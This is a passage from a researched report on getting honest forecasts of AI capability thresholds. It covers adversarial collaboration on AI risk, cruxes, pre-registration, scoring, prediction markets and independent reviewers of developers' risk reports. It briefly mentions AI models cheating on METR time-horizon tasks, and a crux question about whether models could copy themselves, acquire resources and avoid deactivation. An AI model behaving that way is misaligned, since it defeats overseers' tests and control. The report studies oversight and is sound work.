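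Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) later repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*. The error appeared for Linda but not for a second character, James, and ambiguity did not explain it.

### What each step prevents

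Mellers and colleagues listed suggestions based on their experience, including some they wished they had followed. Each suggestion makes one kind of bias harder but leaves others possible.

| Step | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the question | Changing the standard once the answer looks unwelcome | Choosing a question that hardly matters |
| Agree on the test | Designing a test that one side is sure to win | Refusing every test that might go badly |
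| Record what each result would change | Explaining away a disappointing result | Promising to change very little |
| Let an arbiter settle disputes and hold the data | Burying results, or rechecking only the unwelcome ones | The arbiter's own stake |
| Allow each side one further study | Demanding new tests until one goes well | Choosing the follow-up most likely to help |
| Publish jointly by a deadline | Publishing only the convenient half | Selection of who takes part |

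These steps mostly limit what people can do with new evidence. They come too late to prevent the bias people acquire when they first take a side. They also do little to stop participants from strategically misreporting their beliefs to an arbiter at the start. But someone who has promised in writing to change their mind will find it embarrassing not to.

The need to agree on a test can also lead people to choose a less useful one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which describes part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that researchers who look for experiments where every theory makes a prediction may end up testing something peripheral. A developer and its critics could easily agree to test a model on a biology quiz, then find that neither side considers the score strong evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

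Participants in adversarial collaborations seldom abandon their positions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave complicated answers, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit".

### The trial on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a much larger dispute, over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The same disagreement had appeared in its 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in that tournament were more worried about AI than superforecasters were, and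 that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

For the follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began looking for these participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

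Participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each had a video call with someone from the other camp. They had to summarise the other person's view and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would bring them closer together. Moderators led most of the calls and stepped in when discussion on the forum turned combative. The Institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

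The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring. So at least some of the concerned group's five-point drop came from these responses rather than the debate.

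### Why so few people changed their minds

Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. At the end, each camp could list the other's best arguments much as its opponents had. Most participants also said they were satisfied with the other group, though a few complained that they had been misunderstood. But the two camps had mostly exchanged arguments, which gave them little new evidence about AI.

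Much of the disagreement was about timing. In both groups, the median forecast was a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median chances that AI would do one of several kinds of severe harm within a thousand years were also fairly similar, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. For such harm before 2100, they were 7.6% and 35%. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned.

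These dates reflected different ideas of what counts as good evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted predictions that depend on a long chain of reasoning. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked whether concerned people trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects too, since trusting them only about AI might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to argue this way, because precedent supports the other side.

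A comment in the same discussion suggested that AI safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster could raise an estimate from 0.1% to 2% and lose very little. That gives the concerned group a reason to resist persuasion, but the results don't show that it did so more than the sceptics. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, and both groups' medians moved by about a fifth of their starting values. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible explanation for the lack of convergence, but their project could not separate it from honest differences in judgement.

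Another weakness was that the project's rules assigned a panel of the funder's own researchers to decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. This can hardly have mattered for a question about the end of humanity, but it would matter a great deal for a question about a threshold that a model might cross next year.

### Measuring a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them due to resolve by 2030. The organisers turned 33 into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for longer forecasts on four. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their estimate of the AI risk if the answer was yes. The organisers then worked out the estimate for a "no", because the two must average to what the person believes today:

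risk today = P(yes) × risk if yes + P(no) × risk if no

A good crux is a question whose answer would, on average, bring two people's views closer together. If a critic and a developer's researcher disagree about whether the developer's models will cross a biological threshold within two years, the result of a laboratory trial due next year could be a crux.

| | Critic | Researcher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
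| Chance of crossing, today | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Chance that the trial shows large uplift | 50% | 10% | |
| Chance of crossing if it does | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Chance of crossing if it does not | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

To average the two later gaps, they need a single probability for the trial. Rosenberg and colleagues combined people's probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The critic's odds are 1 to 1 and the researcher's are 1 to 9, so the combined odds are √(1 × 1/9) = 1/3, which is a probability of 25%. The expected gap after the trial is

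0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 25 = 22.5 points

so the trial would close 17.5 of the 40 points on average.

The trial works well as a crux because the two people expect different results. If they had agreed on its chances, their expected gap could not have fallen below the 40 points they started with, because each person's later estimates must average to their present one. People who want a crux should therefore look for something they would bet on differently.

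#### The best question in the study

The question that most narrowed the disagreement between sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

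In the middle pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Their combined probability of a "yes" was about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would close about 1.2 of the 22.7 points on average, or 5%, leaving almost all the disagreement in place. They used a logarithmic measure of disagreement, whereas simply averaging the gaps, as in the example above, gives about 1.0 point.

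Tests of dangerous capabilities mattered to both groups. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR found these capabilities, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that it would. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to about 23% if METR found none by 2030. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from years passing without an alarming result, so it is important that METR report reassuring results as readily as frightening ones and that developers let it test thoroughly.

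Many commonly debated questions were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate on learning whether American economic growth would average 4% a year to 2030, or whether the government would require tests before release. For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

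A question can also surprise both sides without being a crux. The median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems, so the answer is almost certainly yes. But the groups' median estimates of the danger given a yes were 20% and 0.12%, close to their existing estimates, so by their own account neither group has much reason to revise its view.

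These measurements are rough, and with so few participants, many of the questions were not reliably better than others. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. One question asked about AI killing increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk if the answer were "yes" was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the estimate was 17%, so the same event went from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of policy news.

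Wording also caused trouble. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, a reader objected that, if a model needs specialised hardware, one of the project's criteria was far harder to meet than those listed beside it. Two people who read such a criterion differently can appear to disagree about AI when they actually disagree about what would meet the criterion.

### Using the method for capability thresholds

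Forecasts of when AI will reach dangerous capabilities suit adversarial collaboration better than forecasts about the year 2100. A test can settle part of the dispute within months, while participants still remember what they promised, and its results are firmer evidence than each other's arguments. For instance, forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together after they saw the results of the laboratory trial with novices.

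But the answer can also cost somebody money. No participant in 2023 risked delaying an employer's product by conceding a point. A developer's researcher who agrees to a fair test might delay one, and a campaigner who agrees might lose an example that donors find persuasive. The developer may therefore hold out for a test so hard that no current model could pass, and the critics may hold out for one that existing models already pass.

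Confidence can help the two sides find a fair test. If a developer sincerely believes that its model is far below a threshold, and its critics sincerely believe that it is close, each side should expect the same test to support its view. The calculation above shows that such tests make the best cruxes. A developer that privately shares its critics' view has more reason to refuse the test. But refusal is only weak evidence of misreporting, because tests are expensive and may expose commercial secrets or dangerous information.

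Some exchanges in 2025 and 2026 used parts of the method. METR told Anthropic where it disagreed before publishing its review of the February 2026 risk report, but saw the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 only after Anthropic had used the answers. If they had designed the survey together, METR could have raised its objections in time to change the questions. *AI 2027* and the sceptic who answered it disagree about video games in a way that can be clearly tested, but the disagreement is a useful crux only if both sides say how much the result would change their wider views.

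#### A collaboration over one threshold

Suppose a developer and its critics disagree about a threshold like Anthropic's for new biological weapons, which concerns whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. A collaboration might go like this:

1. Four of the developer's biologists and four outside critics choose an arbiter whom neither side pays. They fix the wording of the threshold for the length of the project.
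2. Each participant confidentially tells the arbiter how likely the developer's models are to cross the threshold within two years.
3. They design a harmless substitute for weapons work. Teams of recent PhDs tackle a hard but safe problem in biology, some with the model and others with a leading specialist, and graders score the results without knowing who had which. Both sides get the same budget to draw out the model's abilities.
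4. Before the test, everyone records the probability they would give if the teams with the model matched the others, and if they fell clearly short.
5. If anyone asks to recheck a result, the arbiter applies the same check to every team.
6. Each side may propose one further test. They publish together by a fixed date, after the arbiter removes anything too dangerous to print.

Mellers and colleagues recommend that the arbiter be free to publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. A developer would then have to give up the kind of veto Anthropic had over METR's review, which may be the hardest term to accept. The arbiter would also need guaranteed access to the model, since the developer could otherwise end the project by withdrawing access.

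The confidential forecasts would make it easier for staff to be candid and would help outsiders check for strategic misreporting. If the biologists' average was 40% while their employer publicly called the danger remote, outsiders would have good reason to ask why. With only four people, however, a manager might guess who had said what. The developer could also send its least worried employees, so perhaps the arbiter should draw names at random from everyone who works on the tests.

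Developers might also replace a model before the results of a study on it are available. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks apart, and participants in the novice trial needed eight weeks for the laboratory work alone. The collaborators would therefore have to agree at the start how a result for one model should affect their forecasts for its successors.

AI might save some time in adversarial collaborations. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes its use in a dispute between psychologists. But in a dispute over a capability threshold, critics would have good reason to object if the assistant were the developer's own model.

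Employees also cannot commit their company to act on their conclusions. Even if all four biologists decided that the threshold was close, the developer could still determine that it was not. It would then have to explain publicly why it disagreed with its own staff about a test they had helped to design.

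## Pre-registered forecasts and scoring

An adversarial collaboration needs both sides' consent, which a developer can refuse, but anyone can pre-register a forecast alone by publishing it with its resolution criteria before the outcome is known. Pre-registration makes it harder for the forecaster or a critic to reinterpret the forecast once they know which reading would help them. The forecaster's stake can still influence the forecast itself.

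### What to fix in advance

| Fixed in advance | What nobody can then do |
|---|---|
| Model or date | Stretch "soon" until the forecast comes true, or wait for a more convenient model |
| Test | Swap in an easier or harder one |
| Elicitation effort | Make the model look weak by trying briefly, or strong by adding attempts |
| Pass mark | Move the line once the score is in sight |
| Analysis | Drop awkward tasks, or choose how to combine several results after seeing them |
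| Who resolves it, and from what source | Mark their own forecast |
| Publication whatever the result | Bury an unwelcome answer |

A complete forecast might give a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2027, a model on sale will raise novices' success on three named laboratory tasks by at least 10 percentage points. AISI would test this in a trial of 200 novices. Half would work without AI, and half would get ten hours' training with the model, with its safety filters off. AISI would include everyone who started in the results and publish them within 60 days.

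A pre-registered forecast must do more than name a test if the test's owner can alter it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that some companies report results on published benchmarks they have modified significantly, without clearly explaining the changes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question on whether the people who built a test first published a plan with their criteria for including and excluding tasks.

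Elicitation is the hardest item to specify in advance, because better methods will probably appear before the forecast comes due. A plan that names today's scaffold would make next year's model look weaker than it is. A safer plan sets a rule and a budget, such as the best publicly known method at up to $500 per task.

Pre-registered plans can also turn out to have faults. The remedy is to report both the planned result and the corrected one, and explain the change. METR did something similar when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating. If it had registered one treatment as the main one beforehand, readers would have had less reason to suspect it of choosing the headline figure to suit an audience.

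### Choosing the rule afterwards

Suppose testers give a model five independent tests. Each test has a 20% chance of raising a false alarm if the model is below the threshold, and an 80% chance of raising a correct alarm if it is above. The testers must decide how many alarms count as crossing the threshold.

| Rule | Finds a crossing when the model is below | Finds a crossing when the model is above |
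|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% | 99.97% |
| At least three alarms | 5.8% | 94% |
| All five alarms | 0.2⁵ = 0.03% | 33% |

An advocate who can count any one of the five alarms as a crossing will wrongly flag two out of three harmless models, while a developer that can insist on all five will miss two out of three dangerous ones. Requiring three alarms works well for both harmless and dangerous models, and both sides might accept that rule before the tests.

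About 67% of the time, at least one alarm but fewer than five will sound, and whoever picks the rule after the tests can announce either answer. That percentage is the same whether the model is above or below the threshold, so when the results are mixed, the announcement reflects only what the announcer wanted. Real tests share tasks and methods, so they agree more often than independent tests would, which leaves somewhat less room for choice.

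### Results in other sciences

Medical researchers have long had a similar freedom, since those who measure many outcomes in a trial can usually find one that improved. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. The 25 later trials all declared their outcomes beforehand, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

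Much else changed around 2000, and fewer good heart drugs may have been left to discover. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a change in the use of placebos as the explanation, because trials compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If neither of the two successes was among those 12, researchers free to choose which outcome to emphasize could have reported 14 successes out of 25, or 56%, almost the same as the earlier rate.

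Psychologists have gone further with Registered Reports, in which, before researchers collect any data, a journal reviews their plan and promises to publish the study. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, over 300 journals offer the format. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of that gap may exist because researchers save the format for ideas they doubt.

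Weaker forms of pre-registration have a poorer record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded Registered Reports and compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no smaller. In economics, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials. It found no evidence that registration alone reduced selective analysis or selective publication, but it found signs of a reduction when researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

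A developer that registered only "we expect to cross the biological threshold in 2028" would gain credibility without giving up much freedom. An analysis plan and a promise to publish seem to limit that freedom most, and a party with a stake has the most reason to leave them out.

### Why honesty gets the best score

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts because it squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that a model will cross a threshold within a year. If the penalty were the difference itself, without squaring, it would average 0.42 for stating 30% and 0.30 for stating 0%, so the forecaster would score best by claiming to be certain that the model won't cross the threshold.

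However, the incentive is weak. Suppose a developer holds the same belief, loses $10,000 for each point of Brier penalty, and gains $5,000 for each percentage point it takes off its public forecast, because a lower figure makes costly rules less likely. Stating 10% costs it 0.2² × $10,000 = $400 and earns it $100,000. Stating 0% would leave it even better off. The penalty would have to be $25 million a point to limit the understatement to one percentage point, according to the earlier formula for how far a stake shifts a forecast.

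No tournament will pay a company enough to outweigh what it gains from forecasting a convenient date. Scoring is more promising for individuals, such as a developer's biologists forecasting confidentially, because they may personally gain so little from a convenient date that a modest prize would outweigh it.

### Track records, tournaments and markets

A published track record could matter more to companies than a prize if customers, insurers or regulators act on it. The record has to compare forecasters on the same questions, because someone can get an almost perfect Brier score without any particular skill by giving a 1% chance to a hundred things that nobody expects.

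Tournaments pay individuals to be accurate, but a single large prize can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. If every entrant believes an event has a 60% chance and says so, they all tie. If one entrant says 100% while the rest say 60%, that entrant will win outright 60% of the time. Organisers can avoid this by paying everyone in line with their score instead of rewarding only the winner.

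In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 40 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 40%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so the market rewards accuracy without anyone having to score the forecasts.

A trader with a stake can try to move the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the event happens, the true chance is 40%, and a developer sells contracts until the price falls to 20 cents. The developer expects to lose up to 20 cents per contract, or at most $20,000 on 100,000 contracts, which is cheap if a legislator reads the price as a neutral forecast. The attempt should fail in a busy market, because anyone who still believes the chance is 40% can buy at 20 cents and expect to double their money.

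Inside knowledge complicates that defence. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model's test results can buy a contract at 40 cents when the chance is 90%, and the trade makes the price more accurate. But outsiders who know that insiders are trading will hesitate to bet against a large sale, because the seller may be one of them. A developer trying to mislead the market could exploit this caution. An employee who holds contracts and works on the threshold determination has a new reason to prefer one answer, so anyone who helps resolve a question should be barred from trading on it.

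Prices can also be misleading when nobody is manipulating them. An employee whose shares would fall if their company had to pause might buy contracts that pay out if a capability threshold is crossed, as insurance, and pay more than they think the contracts are worth.

### When developers resolve their own questions

Many questions about thresholds resolve on what a developer announces, so forecasters have to predict the company's behaviour as well as the technology. If there is a 70% chance that a model will reach a dangerous score, and a 60% chance that the developer would publish it, the chance that the question resolves "yes" is only 42%. Forecasters who predicted 2025 hacking scores overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report them. A developer that has registered its own forecast could also time its determination that a model has crossed the threshold to match that forecast.

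The best approach is to name an outside resolver with guaranteed access to the model and to keep the threshold's original wording even if the developer later rewrites its policy. It also helps to ask forecasters separately whether the model will pass an outsider's test and whether the developer will declare that the model has reached the threshold. If the model passes the test but the developer declares nothing, the discrepancy is public and the developer has to explain it.

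Outside resolvers make mistakes too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* first gave the top score on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the forecast error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Resolution criteria should therefore name the source of the score and a cutoff date for corrections.

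### Forecasts that change the outcome

A credible warning may lead a government or developer to prevent the event, which makes the forecaster look wrong. Suppose a capability has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 if nobody pauses development and a 20% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a pause is 50%, the overall chance of the capability arriving is 40%. If the forecast raises the chance of a pause to 80%, the overall chance falls to 28%.

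This affects forecasts of harm more than forecasts of ability. Filters and vetting can keep a model from helping an attacker, but testers can switch them off to measure what the model can do. For actions that slow the technology itself, forecasters can record the 60% and the 20% separately, along with a definition of a pause, and the scorer can use whichever forecast applies. The definition has to be set in advance, or a forecaster could later blame a miss on any slowdown.

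Forecasters can also replace the date with a quantity, for example by asking about the first model trained with ten times the computing power used for today's largest. A pause would then delay scoring but leave the question the same. But better algorithms can let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that forecasters also need to track data, architecture and training methods.

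### Forecasters who publish only their successes

Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 80%, and six come true. Their average Brier penalty is 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. If they report only the six successes, their average penalty is 0.04, which looks excellent.

Selective publication can be severe even when lives are at stake. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results.

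The best remedy is a register of dated forecasts that someone other than the forecaster keeps and from which nobody can delete entries. A developer that cannot reveal a forecast yet could submit it sealed and open it after the outcome. To stop the developer from opening only its accurate forecasts, the scorer could give the worst possible score to any forecast still sealed after its due date. Registers need enforcement, though. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that even in medicine, the registered share of published randomised trials rose only from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

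### Dates too distant to check

A forecast that can't be scored for years does little to keep the forecaster careful and gives them nothing to learn from in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that forecasts based on dangerous-capability tests had no track record, and that there might be few generations of models left in which to build one.

Forecasters can be scored sooner if they register yearly probabilities and predictions of intermediate results. In January 2026, a forecaster who now works at METR published predictions for the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the forecaster called the ones about software engineering "much too conservative". If the only forecast had been for 2035, this correction might have taken years.

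Success on intermediate questions may not carry over to the one that matters, as the gap between virology tests and laboratory work suggests. Forecasters can partly address this by saying beforehand how each result would change their longer-term forecast. Parry and colleagues asked for this in their survey on the novice laboratory trial. The median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

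Researchers can get much faster feedback from small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes forecasts of when small language models would develop induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The training runs differed only in their random starting point. A precursor inside each model gave a median warning of 975 training steps, and its timing correlated closely with the arrival of the ability (0.977). A rule based on the model's overall error achieved an equally high correlation but gave only 50 steps' warning. The precursor method then passed a blind test that the researchers had registered in advance.

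The method also raised no false alarms on 18 models trained with the ability blocked. That is encouraging, although zero out of 18 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. A bigger limitation is that the test used induction heads, which are simple and appear in models that are cheap to train. No one can train 18 frontier models that differ only in whether they could help build a weapon.

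### Who lodges dated forecasts now

Outside forecasters do most of the pre-registered forecasting and scoring. The monthly expert panel and the AI Futures Project both publish dated predictions and revisit them later. Parry and colleagues' forecasters have also predicted the results of future laboratory trials. Their median forecast for the success rate of novices with AI is 7% if someone repeats the trial in 2026 and 11% if someone repeats it in 2030. These forecasts could be checked by running a new trial. METR, which tests models, projected how long a task OpenAI's models could complete by April 2026, but did not present this as a probability that anyone could score.

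Developers are more willing to give dates for finishing safeguards than for when their models will become dangerous. Anthropic archives every goal from its safety roadmap and promises to report whether it met each one. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. The public version is redacted, but all full-time employees can see the full version. A company could also archive its capability forecasts and report on their accuracy, although it has far more control over when it finishes a safeguard than over when a model becomes dangerous.

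Governments mostly rely on forecasts made by others. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 specialists helped to write for policymakers, uses work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD. No government appears to keep a public, scored list of its own predictions about capability thresholds.

Many thresholds would be hard to forecast precisely even if a developer wanted to. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Commitments were often so vague that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept them. The largest developers have since published fuller frameworks, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026)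 finds that these still sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Pre-registration is not yet common in AI research either. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI journals and conferences do not require it and argues that they should.

### The EU's estimates as a register

The timeline estimates required by the EU's code of practice are the nearest thing to an official register of threshold forecasts. The *Safety & Security Chapter* already has some of the rules such a register needs. Signatories set their risk tiers in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that this keeps them from shifting their tolerance just before a release. Each time signatories update a framework, they must give it a version number and date and explain what changed and why. They must also reassess the framework at least once a year after a model goes on sale, so an old estimate should remain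 on record beside the new one.

The code also lets a developer submit a range of dates without saying how likely the capability is to arrive within it, so the estimate cannot be scored. The developer is also the first to judge whether its model has reached a tier. The code contains no instruction to compare estimates with outcomes, and it treats what developers submit about future plans as "subject to change". The public gets at most a summary of each framework, from which the developer may remove commercial secrets. METR (2025) includes a section on estimated timelines in its sample framework for companies that want to follow the code, but including that section does not ensure that the estimates are precise.

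The AI Office could fill most of these gaps without publishing anything sensitive. It could ask each signatory for the probability of reaching its next tier within one, two and three years, have an outside tester help judge whether the tier was reached, and publish only the scores. The chapter's drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 developers. If ten of them each gave these three probabilities for four risks, the Office would receive 120 forecasts a year, although the results from a single surprising model could settle many of them at once.

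There is little sign of this so far. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary of a July meeting between signatories and the Office, covers how to monitor models after release but does not mention the estimates. When the code appeared in 2025, its drafters complained that nobody at the Office was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI, and recommended a unit to do it. Such a unit could also keep the scores.

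The Office could then use safety margins to encourage accuracy, which would work better than a prize. Signatories must already leave a margin that reflects how accurate similar assessments have been, so the Office could expect wider margins from developers that had forecast dates that proved too late. But a developer that honestly forecasts a near date may have to act at once, while one that forecasts a distant date faces the consequences only when the forecast fails, perhaps several models later.

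## Independent reviewers and lighter consequences

Scoring forecasts would not change who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer that honestly reported a crossing would still face immediate consequences. An outsider could check that decision or make it instead, or the developer could lighten the consequences of reporting a crossing. Policymakers could also turn to forecasters, including AI systems, that gain little from predicting any particular date.

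### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Under its July 2026 policy, it looks for outside reviewers who understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on" it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. Since April the company has also needed the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and elect part of its board.

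Anthropic gives reviewers the full report, except for anything it has to withhold for legal reasons, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess its reasoning, state where they disagree, and judge whether anything important was cut from the public version. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers, so it is possible that no outsider will see all of it.

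Anthropic has to obtain a review only if the report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses its automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

Under these conditions, a developer that wrongly decides its model is below the threshold does not have to have that decision reviewed, and the prospect of a compulsory review gives it one more reason to decide that way. The Trust can fill this gap only if the trustees suspect a mistake.

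In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gave reasons for starting the review requirement late. A reviewer could criticise Anthropic using secret information, and the company could hardly reply without revealing it. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and might donate to the nonprofits that could do the work. He hoped a later requirement would push the company to gain experience before it took effect. But he conceded that review should ideally become compulsory somewhat earlier, and said the threshold was late partly because of a lack of time.

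Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 was based on models it had not yet built, so it is unclear whether this rule already requires a review. The next risk report is due by about February 2027, and Anthropic could argue that a review is still optional because none of the models in the report has crossed the threshold.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has accepted more review than its policy requires, on varying terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

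METR's assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research was much more thorough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluators interviewed staff and saw metrics on how Anthropic trains its models, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers speed up. That aim is reasonable, but it could justify hiding almost any good evidence of what makes AI research faster.

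The access seems to have affected METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, yet it concluded that progress had roughly doubled. Someone who looked only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. An impartial reviewer with only public evidence might therefore have reached a verdict more comfortable for Anthropic than METR's.

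In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and question the people who build it, instead of waiting for a finished report. They also work among those people, which could gradually draw them towards the company's point of view. The experiments on mock trials and company valuations suggest that this can happen even if no one offers them anything.

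Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic also said the money should come from a shared fund or a government. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner and customer, and is the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code.

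Accenture would probably pass the test of not depending entirely on AI developers. Its annual revenue is roughly $70 billion, so even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, at $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue. But Faculty, the much smaller AI business that will lead the evaluation, could depend on the contract far more than its parent does. A rule about income should therefore apply to the unit that does the evaluation.

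The prospect of a job at the company under review can also weaken a reviewer's independence. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's acceleration assessment was discussing a job at Anthropic, a fact METR disclosed. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist, those talks did not count as working for the company, and Anthropic's minimum rules do not mention job offers. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AI evaluators could adopt a similar period and withdraw from a review once they start discussing a job with the company.

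### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested an alternative. About half of the 473 plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also ran back-checks, in which a second team repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

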